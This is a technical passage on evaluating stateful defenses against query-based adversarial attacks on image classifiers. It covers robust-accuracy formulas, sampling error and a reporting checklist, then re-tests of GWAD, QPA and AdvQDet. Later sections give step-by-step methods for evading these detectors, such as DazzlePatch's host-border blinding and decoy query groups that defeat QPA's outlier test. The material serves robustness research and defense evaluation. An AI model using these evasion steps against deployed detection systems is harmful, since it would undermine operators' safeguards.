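robust accuracy = E over (x, y) of [ min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

The term 1{f(x′) = y} is 1 if the classifier labels x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An image therefore counts only if the classifier correctly labels every version of it within the perturbation budget. E is the average over images of the kind the service receives.

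Replacing the minimum with a maximum would make the figure meaningless, because an image would then count as correct if the classifier correctly labeled any allowed version of it. The unaltered original is an allowed version, so the result could never fall below natural accuracy. A maximum is right when the quantity in the brackets measures error, as in the definition by Carlini and colleagues, which averages the largest loss an attacker can cause.

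### Success within a protocol

A query store makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. If an ordinary network scores 0% by this formula, it still scores 0% with Blacklight in front of it, because the same altered images still fool the network. An attacker who already knew one of these images could send it as a first query, and the network would misclassify it.

The service's response also depends on what the store holds at the time, so the same picture can get a label in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon. A test of a stateful defense therefore measures whether a search succeeds within a protocol:

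robust accuracy(Q, S₀) = E over (x, y) of [ min over A ∈ 𝒜(Q) of c(A, x, S₀) ]

Here S₀ is the content of the store when the attack begins, 𝒜(Q) is the set of attacks that send at most Q queries, and c is 1 if the system withstands the attack and 0 if it doesn't. A tester can run only a few members of 𝒜(Q), so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Two testers who start with different store contents measure different quantities, even if they use the same attacks and classifier.

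### Counting the images

1. **Choose the images.** Draw them at random from a test set, separately from any images used to tune the defense, and fix the list before attacking.
2. **Record natural accuracy with the defense on.** Fill the store with ordinary queries, then send each original. An image that gets a wrong label or a refusal is lost from the start.
3. **Run every attack on every remaining image.** Restore the same saved copy of the store before each run, so that one attack's queries don't cause collisions for the next.
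4. **Check each result separately from the attack program.** Confirm that the final image is within the perturbation budget after saving it in the file format the service accepts, and that the classifier mislabels it.
5. **Count an image as lost if any attack produced a valid example.** Divide the number of survivors by the number of images chosen in the first step.

The second step keeps the treatment of refusals consistent. During an attack, a refusal counts against the attacker. If refusals of the originals didn't count against the defense, a system that refused every query would have 100% robust accuracy.

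The fourth step also needs a rule on whether the defense must accept the final example. Ali and colleagues require the final image to be both misclassified and undetected. Square normally meets this condition because it ends on a query that the service has just answered with a wrong label. The rule matters more for query blinding, where the attacker has sent only altered substitutes and still has to send the image itself. Counting the whole attack as a failure after any detection is much stricter.

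An attacker may also want to use the example more than once. A defense with a shared store will reject a second copy until the next reset, because it is identical to the stored first one. For an upload filter that a picture has to pass only once, the tester needs only the first answer. If the attacker plans to send the picture again later, the tester should also resend it, with the store in the state it would be in by then.

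Defenses that return random or false labels need one more check, because a wrong label may be due to chance. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, suggests judging an example against a randomized model by its average result over several calls. With a stateful defense, the repeated calls would collide with each other, so the tester has to restore the store to its saved state before each call.

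### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a tester chooses 1,000 images and the defended system labels 917 of them correctly. A score-based attack succeeds on 820 of these, a hard-label attack succeeds on 850, and both succeed on 790.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong or refused before any attack | 83 |
| Broken by both attacks | 790 |
| Broken only by the score-based attack | 30 |
| Broken only by the hard-label attack | 60 |
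| Survived both | 37 |

Separately, the attacks leave 917 − 820 = 97 and 917 − 850 = 67 images, or 9.7% and 6.7%. Together they break 820 + 850 − 790 = 880 images, which leaves 37, so the robust accuracy is 3.7%. A program that took the maximum by mistake would count an image as lost only if both attacks broke it, and would report 12.7%, which is higher than for either attack alone.

The two separate rates do not determine the 3.7%, since they are compatible with any combined figure from 0% to 6.7%, depending on how much the two sets of broken images overlap. Treating the attacks as independent would give about 0.7%, which is too low here because images that resist one attack tend to resist the other.

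Goodfellow calls this way of counting attack bundling and shows that the usual alternative, reporting the best single attack, can badly understate a model's vulnerability. If each of n attacks breaks a different one of n images, the best single attack has a success rate of 1/n, although every image is vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same count and add that it makes defenses easier to compare. When attacks are reported separately, one defense may look better than another under one attack and worse under a second, with no way to decide which defense is stronger.

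The method assumes that an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result. Goodfellow points out that account bans can prevent this, but that an attacker with a copy of the model can avoid bans by experimenting offline. An attacker without a copy must query the real system for every attempt. If each of two attacks gets 100,000 queries and a fresh store, the combined figure describes an attacker who happens to pick the right attack for each image, or who can make 200,000 queries and reset the store between attacks.

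A tester can also run the attacks in sequence, with all of them sharing one query budget and one store. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, this would probably change little, because successful OARS attacks needed at most a few thousand queries on average. On ImageNet, where some needed tens of thousands, the order of the attacks and the division of the budget could matter a lot.

White-box tests commonly count an image as lost if any of several attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks scored this way. In all but one of 49 cases, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the defense's designers had reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. Stronger attacks, rather than the combined count, probably explain most of the difference.

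The counting rule also applies to stateful defenses, but the four attacks are unsuitable for testing them. Three need the model's gradients, and the fourth, Square, never succeeded against Blacklight when Feng and colleagues ran it with its default settings.

*RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public ranking of defended classifiers, reports that AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Square is the weaker attack and shouldn't find much that the stronger ones miss, so such a result suggests that the gradient-based attacks are not working properly. In the example above, the tester would look first at the 30 images that only the score-based attack broke and the 60 that only the hard-label attack broke, since retuning each attack might let it break many of the images it missed.

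### Keeping the norms apart

Attacks should be counted together only if they share a threat model, meaning the same assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For example, Feng and colleagues limited the change in every pixel value to 0.05 for NES and Square, but limited only the root-mean-square change to 0.05 for hard-label attacks such as SurFree. An image that only SurFree breaks may have no adversarial example within Square's limit, so counting it as broken could understate the robust accuracy for that limit.

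The tester should therefore calculate a separate figure for each norm. Here the two sets of allowed changes are nested, so every valid result from NES or Square also counts toward the root-mean-square figure, but not the other way round. The tester can also report a union over both norms if it is labeled as allowing the attacker to make either kind of change.

Ali and colleagues' results for GWAD, a defense that looks for attack patterns in the changes between successive queries, show how much robust accuracy depends on the norm. They ran ordinary Square on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and scored the results under two limits. The first required the ℓ∞ norm of the change to be within the stated budget. The second, which GWAD's designers had used, required the ℓ2 norm of the change to be at most a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm.

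| Budget given to Square | Success under the ℓ∞ limit | Success under the relative ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.8% | 63.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 14.9% |

The larger budget made Square more successful by the first measure but much less successful by the second, because most of its finished images exceeded the ℓ2 limit. The run with the smaller budget had already broken 63.7% of images under that limit, so at most about 36% survive, not the 85% that the 14.9% figure alone would suggest. Filtering an attack's results by a limit the attack did not enforce gives a very loose bound, so measuring ℓ2 robustness properly requires an attack that works within the ℓ2 limit from the start.

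### Converting attack success rates

Many papers report only an attack success rate (ASR), and the conversion to robust accuracy depends on which images the tester attacked. If the tester attacked only images that the system first labeled correctly, then

robust accuracy = natural accuracy × (1 − ASR)

In the worked example, the combined ASR is 880/917 = 96.0%, so robust accuracy is 91.7% × 4.0% ≈ 3.7%. If the tester attacked all 1,000 images and counted the 83 initial errors as successes, the ASR is 96.3% and robust accuracy is 1 − ASR, again 3.7%. If the tester instead divides the 880 successes by all 1,000 images, the result is 88.0%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 12%, more than three times the correct figure, because it counts the 83 initial errors as images that withstood the attack.

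Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example requires a correctly classified original. The choice matters most when natural accuracy is low. Against Blacklight, OARS-Square succeeded on 84% of ImageNet images, and the classifier's natural accuracy was 78.3%. Robust accuracy was therefore 12.5% if all the attacked images were initially classified correctly, and 16% if initial errors counted as successes.

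When Ali and colleagues ran ordinary Square against AdvQDet, it succeeded on 4.5% of images, all on the first query. They attribute these successes to the classifier rather than the detector, which had no earlier query to compare with the first. But Square's first query normally contains stripes at full strength. If the classifier was right about the originals, these are genuine adversarial examples, and they lower the robust accuracy of the whole system even though no query store could have stopped them.

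Success rates for targeted attacks are even harder to convert to robust accuracy. A targeted success on a correctly classified image is also an untargeted success, but a failure shows only that the attacker couldn't reach one class. OARS-HopSkipJump's targeted success rate of 82% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 therefore implies an untargeted robust accuracy of at most about 17%, and the true figure could be far lower. A tester can get a tighter bound by targeting each of the nine wrong classes and counting the image as non-robust if any attempt succeeds. Carlini and colleagues mention that this sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack.

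Excluding images can distort the attack success rate in either direction. Suppose the tester in the worked example runs the hard-label attack only on the 97 images that survived the score-based attack. The hard-label attack breaks 60 of them, a success rate of 62%, although it would break 93% of all the images that were classified correctly before any attack. The 62% is low because the score-based attack had already broken the easy images, which were then excluded.

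Dropping runs that crashed or found no starting image overstates an attack's success rate. If an attack breaks 60 of 100 images, fails on 20 and can't start on the other 20, leaving out the images it couldn't start on raises its success rate from 60% to 75%. Those 20 images count as robust until some attack breaks them.

### Sampling error

Since attacks on stateful defenses take many queries, testers often use only 100 images. For s survivors among n images, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

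(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 8 survivors in 100, the interval runs from about 4% to 15%. With no survivors in 100, robust accuracy could still be about 3%, because if 3% of all images were robust, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The 37 survivors in 1,000 from the worked example give an interval of 2.7% to 5.1%.

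Feng and colleagues tested OARS-NES against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 twice. The attack failed on 1 of 100 images in the first test and on 4% of 1,000 images in the second. The second failure rate is four times the first, but the confidence interval for the first test runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so chance can explain the difference. At a robust accuracy of about 4%, a tester needs roughly 1,500 images for a margin of error of one percentage point.

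Comparisons are more precise when both attacks, or both defenses, are tested on the same images, because only the images with different outcomes matter. In the worked example, the two attacks have different outcomes on 90 images. The hard-label attack succeeds on 60 of these and the other attack on 30. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Treating the rates as coming from two separate samples of 1,000 images would give about 1.4%, which is weaker evidence.

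These intervals account only for the choice of images, not for randomness in a single attack run or for attacks that the tester didn't try. An interval of 2.7% to 5.1% therefore describes an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a new attack could lower the robust accuracy below 2.7%. Further restarts can also break more images, so success accumulated over several restarts needs its own column.

### Transfer attacks

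These figures describe attackers who search by querying the service. They don't cover transfer attacks, which attackers prepare on a substitute model. Feng and colleagues excluded these attacks as a separate problem, and Ali and colleagues say nobody has yet systematically tested stateful defenses against them.

The omission can be large. Chen and colleagues measured transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05 against an ordinary network and one trained with ensemble adversarial training. They trained the substitute on the same images as the target. They used FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and a version of Carlini–Wagner (CW), which optimizes the change to the image over many steps.

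| Classifier | Error on originals | FGSM, untargeted | CW, untargeted | CW, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

One FGSM image per original fooled the ordinary network about three-quarters of the time. A stateful defense in front of that network would therefore have a robust accuracy of at most about 26% against an attacker with such a substitute, even if it stopped every query-based attack. Attackers who don't have the training data would probably do worse.

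The adversarially trained network resisted the attacks much better. FGSM's success rate of 14.4% is almost the same as the network's error rate on unaltered images, which suggests that the success rate includes those errors and that the attack caused hardly any new ones. If so, accuracy under the stronger CW attack was 83.6%. If the success rate counts only images that the network originally classified correctly, accuracy under CW was about 71%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.8 points.

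Chen and colleagues then added their detector to this network and ran their best query-based attacks on 100 images, with up to 200,000 queries each. NES succeeded on 17%, compared with 76% for the best blinded version on the ordinary network. The Boundary attack still succeeded on 95%, setting off 391 alarms on average. The training blocks most transferred images but does little to stop Boundary, while the detector forces a Boundary attacker to replace hundreds of accounts.

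This test is a minimum because it used only one substitute model. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a substitute as close as possible to the defended model, such as the same network without the defense, and adversarial examples built to fool several models at once. A tester can send the defended model one such image for each original, report the result in a separate row, and add the broken images to the combined count for the same norm.

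### Reporting checklist

- **Images:** how many, how the tester chose them, and which ones the tester excluded and why.
- **Defense:** all settings, including τ, with natural accuracy and the false positive rate at those settings, and the contents of the store at the start of each attack.
- **Attacker's goal and access:** norm, ε, targeted or untargeted, and scores or labels.
- **Attacker's limits:** queries, accounts and resets, and whether the attacks shared one budget or had one each.
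- **Attacks:** every setting, including those found by tuning, and the success rate with the defense switched off.
- **Success rule:** whether the defense had to accept the final example, and whether initial errors count.
- **Results:** each attack's success rate, the combined robust accuracy for each norm with its 95% interval, and a separate row for transfer attacks.
- **Comparisons:** for earlier defenses, the lowest accuracy anyone has measured under the same threat model, not the designers' original figure.
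- **Data:** a file showing which attack broke which image, so that others can add a new attack and recalculate the total.

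## Re-testing the defenses that reported no successful attacks

Three defenses published in 2024 and 2025 changed what the defender compares, and their designers reported that they resisted OARS, which tunes an attack using the refusals it receives. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) presented GWAD, which examines the changes between successive queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA) evaluates groups of linked queries. *AdvQDet* still compares queries in pairs, but uses a feature extractor trained to resist adversarial noise. In 2026, Ali and colleagues found attacks that worked against all three.

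Ali and colleagues describe each defense as claiming a 0% success rate for OARS. Only AdvQDet's designers reported this for every attack they tried:

| Defense and dataset | NES | Square | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| QPA, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 20% | 5% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| QPA, ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
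| AdvQDet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ali and colleagues recommend five checks for any new stateful defense:

1. Measure the false positive rate.
2. Attack under the ℓ∞ norm, even if the designers used ℓ2.
3. Restart the attack with new random seeds, because operators have to clear the query store from time to time.
4. Try several realistic perturbation budgets.
5. Run an attack designed to avoid this particular detector.

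Their own attacks all used the classifier's scores. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for GWAD and 200 ImageNet images for each of the other two defenses. The classifier had labeled all of these images correctly. When they restarted an attack, they ran it only on the images where earlier runs had failed, and they totaled the successes across runs.

### GWAD

GWAD measures the direction of each change from one query to the next. If δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ is the latest change, the "delta similarity" is the cosine of the angle between the last two changes:

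DS = cos(δᵢ₋₁, δᵢ)

Suppose HopSkipJump sends three probes around one image, x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random noise patterns with thousands of values are almost exactly at right angles to each other and equally long, so

DS ≈ −‖u‖² / (√2‖u‖ × √2‖u‖) = −0.5

NES sends its noisy copies in opposite pairs, and the same calculation gives −0.707. Three unrelated photographs also average about −0.5, and Park and colleagues measured −0.494 for CIFAR-10. But photographs vary much more than noise patterns, so their values spread widely around the average, while the attack's values form a sharp peak.

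GWAD collects the last 256 values in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram as benign or as one of six attacks. According to the supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025), the training data came from only ten images per attack. The benign examples were random numbers from normal distributions instead of real queries.

The strength of the noise cancels out of the cosine, which explains why OARS-NES failed. Park and colleagues tried OARS-NES at four noise settings, and GWAD's detection rate was 100% at each. On unrelated images, GWAD had no false positives on CIFAR-10 and a rate of 0.03% on ImageNet. On successive movie frames, it flagged 18% of ordinary queries, compared with 25% for Blacklight.

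GWAD was trained on six attacks, all untargeted and with an ℓ2 limit, and Square was not among them. GWAD detected two attacks it had not trained on, QEBA and SurFree. But when Ali and colleagues ran ordinary Square with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.8% of images according to their results table, or 99.4% according to their text, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. With a smaller budget, as described earlier, Square also succeeded on most images within Park and colleagues' own ℓ2 limit.

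Square's queries probably avoid detection because they do not resemble random noise. Ali and colleagues started with squares covering 80% of the image, so the changes overlap by very different amounts and the cosines between them vary widely, as they do for photographs. With many squares per query, these differences average out and the changes look more like noise. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that GWAD detects Square more easily when it changes several squares at once. OARS-Square changes several at once to avoid collisions, which may be why it succeeded on only 5% of images in the original test. Park and colleagues had tested this adapted version but not ordinary Square, which was far more effective.

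Square also needs few queries, averaging 17 on CIFAR-10 in *AdvQDet*'s tests without a defense. If the history is full of ordinary queries when the attack starts, 17 attack queries make up only 7% of it. Park and colleagues had already found that GWAD misses attacks diluted this much. Its detection was perfect with up to 1.5 benign queries per attack query, fell to about 80% with two, and was almost zero with ten.

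A shorter history makes dilution harder. When Ali and colleagues reduced the history to 16 values, GWAD flagged 36% of the queries at ε = 0.05, but Square still succeeded on 99.5% of images.

To counter dilution, Park and colleagues propose GWAD+, which first discards queries that do not resemble any of the last 100. It compares the images as 32 × 32 outline drawings. With ten benign queries per attack query, GWAD+ detected more than 99% of attacks. Ali and colleagues do not report testing GWAD+, so the 99.8% applies only to GWAD without the filter. On a busy service, the filter could discard attack queries too. If only one query in 1,000 belongs to the attack, the last 100 usually contain no earlier attack query for the new one to resemble.

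The supplement to *Mind the Gap* describes another possible weakness, which is that an attacker can disturb the pattern of cosines by repeatedly changing the average of the noise. GWAD detected all such attacks until the variation reached 24% of the image's range of pixel values. At 30%, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 62% of images, but apparently in a test where GWAD was not blocking queries. Variations above 24% should therefore be tested fully with the defense switched on.

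### QPA

QPA uses PIHA's hashes for color images but does not reject a query just because it resembles one earlier query. It processes each query in four steps.

1. **Link.** Connect the query to the most similar earlier one, unless their similarity is below a minimum set from ordinary images.
2. **Score the group.** Add up the similarities along all the links in the group that the query has joined.
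3. **Find outliers.** Use Grubbs's test, a standard statistical test, to find groups with unusually high scores.
4. **Check the shape.** Pass those groups to a neural network trained to tell the branching structure of an attack from accidental links between ordinary queries.

QPA then rejects queries that belong to a group it has judged malicious. Because the second step adds up the similarities between queries, it is harder for an attacker to avoid detection by adding noise. If the noise reduces each similarity to 0.2, a chain of 101 queries still scores 100 × 0.2 = 20. Three near-identical uploads by an ordinary user, with similarities of 0.95, score only 2 × 0.95 = 1.9.

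This approach greatly reduced false positives on video. On frames from YouTube videos of faces, QPA flagged 0.23% of queries, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. The paper's OARS figures for Blacklight and PIHA are probably copied from Feng and colleagues, because all 36 results that appear in both papers are identical. Blacklight's average is lower in this paper only because the average also includes MNIST.

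QPA examines only groups of more than 15 queries, so an attacker gets some answers before QPA can react. The designers attribute OARS's successes on CIFAR-10 to this delay, because some attacks found an adversarial example within ten queries.

An ordinary Square attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 does the same on ImageNet. In Ali and colleagues' test, it succeeded on 32.5% of images in one run, although QPA rejected 98.1% of its queries. If this run used 700 queries per image, like their other tests of QPA, the attacker received about 13 answers per image. Four restarts raised the success rate to 41.5%.

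Ali and colleagues attribute much of this success to the norm, because the ℓ2 version of Square succeeded on only 1% of images with budgets of 0.5 and 1.0. But for a 224 × 224 color image, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step. QPA's original threat model allowed a root-mean-square change of 0.05, about 19 times as much. Square's successes at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 also stay within that root-mean-square limit, so they count under that threat model.

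Changing 150 squares at once made the attack much stronger. It succeeded on 59.5% of images in one run and 67.5% after four restarts, and the share of rejected queries fell to about 17% in the first run. Changing more squares makes successive queries less similar, so fewer of them join the same group.

OARS-Square searches for a suitable number of squares automatically, but Ali and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 4% of images, or 7% after four restarts. QPA rejected more than 92% of its queries. The search probably failed because QPA's decisions depend on the whole group. The search's first queries build up the group, so later rejections partly reflect those queries instead of the setting being tested. A tester who ran only OARS-Square would have missed most of the weakness, even though the attack adjusts the right parameter.

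Grubbs's test may offer another way past QPA. It measures how far the highest of N scores is above the average, in standard deviations:

G = (Y_max − Ȳ)/s

A group is an outlier if G is above a critical value, though *Query Provenance Analysis* states this condition the wrong way round. An attacker can lower G by creating several large groups. If m groups have the same high score and the others score almost zero, then

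G ≈ √((N − m)(N − 1)/(Nm))

With 1,000 groups and QPA's settings, the critical value is about 4.25, and 53 equally large groups are enough to bring G below it. The attacker could create 52 of them as decoys by repeatedly sending copies of 52 unrelated pictures. With only 20 groups in the test, three large ones would bring G below the critical value. QPA's designers tested only four simultaneous attacks, so a stronger test would use many more large groups.

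### AdvQDet

AdvQDet is closer to the older defenses and differs from them mainly in its feature extractor. It uses the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The designers adapted the encoder through prompt tuning, adding 20 trainable vectors to its input.

They trained these vectors on ImageNet with a contrastive loss. For two versions i and j of the same image in a batch, the loss is

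loss = −log [exp(s(i, j)/T) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/T)]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, k runs over the images in the batch, and T is a constant. The loss is small when the two versions of an image are much more similar to each other than to other images. Half of the training loss comes from ordinary alterations such as cropping, and half from adversarial versions, which the designers made by attacking the encoder itself with a budget of 8/255. The encoder therefore learns to place two versions of an image close together even when an attacker tries to separate them.

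The similarity threshold τ, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, is 0.10 for ImageNet and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. When a query collides, AdvQDet returns the prediction it stored for the earlier image.

AdvQDet's designers tested it against seven unmodified attacks on five datasets. None of the attacks succeeded on any dataset, and AdvQDet detected them after an average of 2.66 queries. But these tests began by querying the clean image, which gave the detector a reference for the next query. An attacker can skip the clean query, as Square did when it fooled the model on 4.5% of images with its first query.

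AdvQDet's designers also tested attackers who know the encoder and use its gradients to make each query look different. They counted an attack as detected if any of its first five queries collided. This rule favors the defense, because AdvQDet does not ban anyone after a collision, so the attacker can continue.

### DazzlePatch

Ali and colleagues designed DazzlePatch, a query-blinding attack that gives every query a different border. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, it works as follows.

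1. **Cut out the center.** Take a central patch of 160 × 160 or 170 × 170 pixels, which is 51% or 58% of the picture.
2. **Place it in another photograph.** Paste the patch into the middle of a host image, so that only the host's border remains visible. Use a new host for every query in the run.
3. **Search inside the patch.** Use Square to change the patch, and keep a change only if the defense answered the query and the score improved.
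4. **Build up confidence.** After the first wrong label, continue the search to make the classifier more confident in its mistake.
5. **Restore the border.** Put the changed patch back into the original picture and check that the classifier still gets it wrong.

The queries differ from the original by far more than ε, but the threat model limits only the final image. In that image, the border is unchanged and every pixel value in the center is within ε of the original.

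The varying borders also affect the classifier's scores, so a change to the patch may seem to help only because of its host. Against AdvQDet, Ali and colleagues therefore tried each change with three hosts and added the results, so a budget of 700 queries allows about 233 changes. Their published pseudocode starts with a best loss of 10,000 and accepts only higher values, so implementing the attack requires correcting that comparison or using the released code.

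Building up confidence matters because removing the host border can restore the correct label. In one run against AdvQDet, skipping the confidence-building step lowered the success rate from 21% to 13.5%.

The hosts also have to be realistic photographs. With random noise as the border, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of the queries and only 5% of the attacks succeeded. Enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures worked almost as badly, with a 97% detection rate, compared with 45% for full-sized photographs in the same test. The encoder seems to ignore meaningless patterns but respond to new objects and scenery. Ali and colleagues used 993 pictures of snowmobiles and snowplows, so a more varied collection might avoid detection more often.

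The next table compares DazzlePatch with an ordinary Square attack that changes 150 squares at a time against QPA and 170 against AdvQDet. Success rates are cumulative over the runs.

| Defense | Runs so far | ε in the latest run | Square, many squares | DazzlePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| QPA | 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| QPA | 10 | 0.07 | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| QPA | 15 | 0.09 | 96.0% | 87.5% |
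| AdvQDet | 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| AdvQDet | 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% |
| AdvQDet | 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% |
| AdvQDet | 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| AdvQDet | 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% |

Square is the better attack on QPA if the attacker loses only one answer per rejection, but DazzlePatch becomes attractive if rejections carry a further penalty. In the first run, QPA rejected 2.6% of DazzlePatch's queries, or about 18 out of 700, compared with about 120 of Square's.

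On AdvQDet, Square's results come almost entirely from its first few queries. The defense flagged 99.7% of all Square queries, which leaves about two answers per run. Each restart gives the attacker about two more random guesses.

### Separating restarts from the perturbation budget

The 75.5% success rate on AdvQDet reflects the combined effect of several changes to the attack. Ali and colleagues' results for individual runs show how many of the 200 images DazzlePatch successfully attacked at each stage.

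| Stage | Runs | Newly broken images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, ε = 0.05 | 1 | 42 | 42 (21%) |
| Restarts with the same patch size | 4 | 27 | 69 (34.5%) |
| Restarts with a larger patch | 5 | 9 | 78 (39%) |
| ε raised to 0.07 | 6 | 30 | 108 (54%) |
| ε raised to 0.09 | 6 | 43 | 151 (75.5%) |

The designers had tested AdvQDet at ε = 0.05, so only the first 78 images count against their claim. At that budget, the restarts nearly doubled the success rate, but later ones helped much less, and the fifth run broke only two new images. The first run at ε = 0.07 used the same patch size and broke 14, so most of that gain probably came from the larger budget.

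Ali and colleagues ran the larger budgets only on images for which the smaller ones had failed. The 75.5% is a valid result for an attacker who may use ε = 0.09 and 22 runs, but it doesn't show how often one run at 0.09 would succeed. A cleaner test would attack all 200 images separately at each budget, with the same number of restarts. A change of 0.09 is also fairly large, about 23 brightness steps per pixel value, though Ali and colleagues say the objects in the altered images are still easy to recognize.

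The 22 runs take up to 15,400 queries per image, well below the 100,000 that the AdvQDet paper allowed. But the attacker also needs the operator to clear the store 21 times, which takes three weeks if the store is cleared daily and nearly two years if it is cleared monthly. The AdvQDet paper estimates that storing 100 million queries takes about 95 gigabytes, so an operator with moderate traffic could keep queries for a long time. For such a service, the 21% from a single run is more relevant. With QPA's daily resets, the five DazzlePatch runs that broke 54.5% of images take about four days.

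### False positives on similar classes

The AdvQDet paper does not report a false positive rate. Ali and colleagues measured how often an image collides with one from a different class. These collisions matter most because they usually give the user a wrong label.

In the test on German traffic signs, some signs had very high rates. AdvQDet's designers use a threshold of τ = 0.05 for this dataset, so the last column shows the results with their setting.

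| Traffic sign | False positives, τ = 0.10 | False positives, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Pedestrian | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

Speed limit signs differ only in their numbers, so an encoder trained to ignore small changes places them close together. A driver-assistance system that received the stored label for a different sign would have the wrong speed limit, even without an attack.

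At τ = 0.10, false positive rates were also high for some images other than traffic signs, including 58% for great white sharks in ImageNet and 97% for one type of skin cancer compared with non-cancerous images. Some other classes had much lower rates, such as 6% for lemons. Ali and colleagues report results for selected classes, so these figures do not give an overall rate for ImageNet. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining the added vectors on the data in question might help. A defender would then have to repeat the attacks, because vectors that better separate similar signs might also separate an attacker's queries.

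They re-tested GWAD and QPA only against attacks and relied on the designers' figures for false positives.

### Random cropping as an added defense

DazzlePatch depends on the borders, so Ali and colleagues tried removing part of them. They combined AdvQDet with random resized cropping, which cuts out a random part of each query and enlarges it to full size. The cropped queries contain less of the host image and more of the repeated patch.

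After 22 runs, with ε raised to 0.09 as before, DazzlePatch succeeded on 49% of images instead of 75.5%. At ε = 0.05, cropping reduced its success rate from 21% to 11% after one run and from 39% to 21.5% after ten. Cropping also raised the share of queries flagged in the first run from 41% to 56%.

Ali and colleagues recovered some of this loss by adapting DazzlePatch to the cropping. They reduced the patch to 130 × 130 pixels, tried each change with 20 hosts instead of three, and raised the budget to 5,000 queries. In one run at ε = 0.05, the success rate rose from 11% to 17%, and the share of flagged queries fell to 17%. Cropping therefore makes the attacker send more queries, but the 49% is not a reliable limit on what an attacker could achieve.

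Square with 170 squares had also reached 49% against AdvQDet without cropping. Ali and colleagues do not report its result with cropping, so the combined defense might be weaker against Square than against DazzlePatch. They also do not report the cropped system's accuracy on ordinary images or how cropping changes its false positive rate. Cropping can remove the object being classified, so a tester should measure both before treating cropping as an improvement.

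### Why OARS failed

OARS depends on finding a setting at which the defense stops rejecting queries and the classifier's answers are still useful. AdvQDet makes such a setting hard to find because its encoder is trained to place even strongly altered copies of an image close together. When Ali and colleagues ran OARS-Square with 700 queries per image, AdvQDet flagged all but about the first three. The attacker had used those three to search for the number of squares, so the attack itself received no answers. Four restarts produced no successful attacks.

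OARS failed for different reasons on the other two defenses. With GWAD, the noise level does not affect the cosines. With QPA, each query in the search can affect the decision about the next one.

The six OARS attacks all rely on adjusting the size of their steps or changes, so their failures against AdvQDet are much weaker evidence of its robustness than six failures by unrelated attacks would be. DazzlePatch succeeded by changing the content around the object, which none of the six attacks adjusts.

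A fixed set of attacks is a useful first test, especially if it includes the unmodified versions. Ordinary Square defeated GWAD, and Square with a fixed number of squares worked on most images protected by QPA. If the standard attacks fail, the tester needs to work out which property of the query stream the defense measures, then look for a way to change it while keeping the answers useful. DazzlePatch now belongs in the standard set too, but like OARS, it doesn't work against every possible defense. A defense that compares only the centers of images would detect it easily.

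Ali and colleagues did not test DazzlePatch with hard labels. They suggest replacing Square with a hard-label attack on the patch, but this would make several parts of the method harder. The attacker could no longer measure confidence after the first wrong label, and that measurement was important for keeping the image misclassified after restoring the border. Each new host would also move the decision boundary, so successive labels might contradict each other.

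AdvQDet's stored answers create a further problem for a hard-label attacker. DazzlePatch updates the patch only after queries that the defense has not flagged, and an attacker can tell which queries were flagged from repeated lists of scores but not from repeated labels. The only results for AdvQDet against hard-label attacks are therefore its designers' own, in which the OARS versions of HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and Boundary all failed.

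### A detector based on the timing of scores

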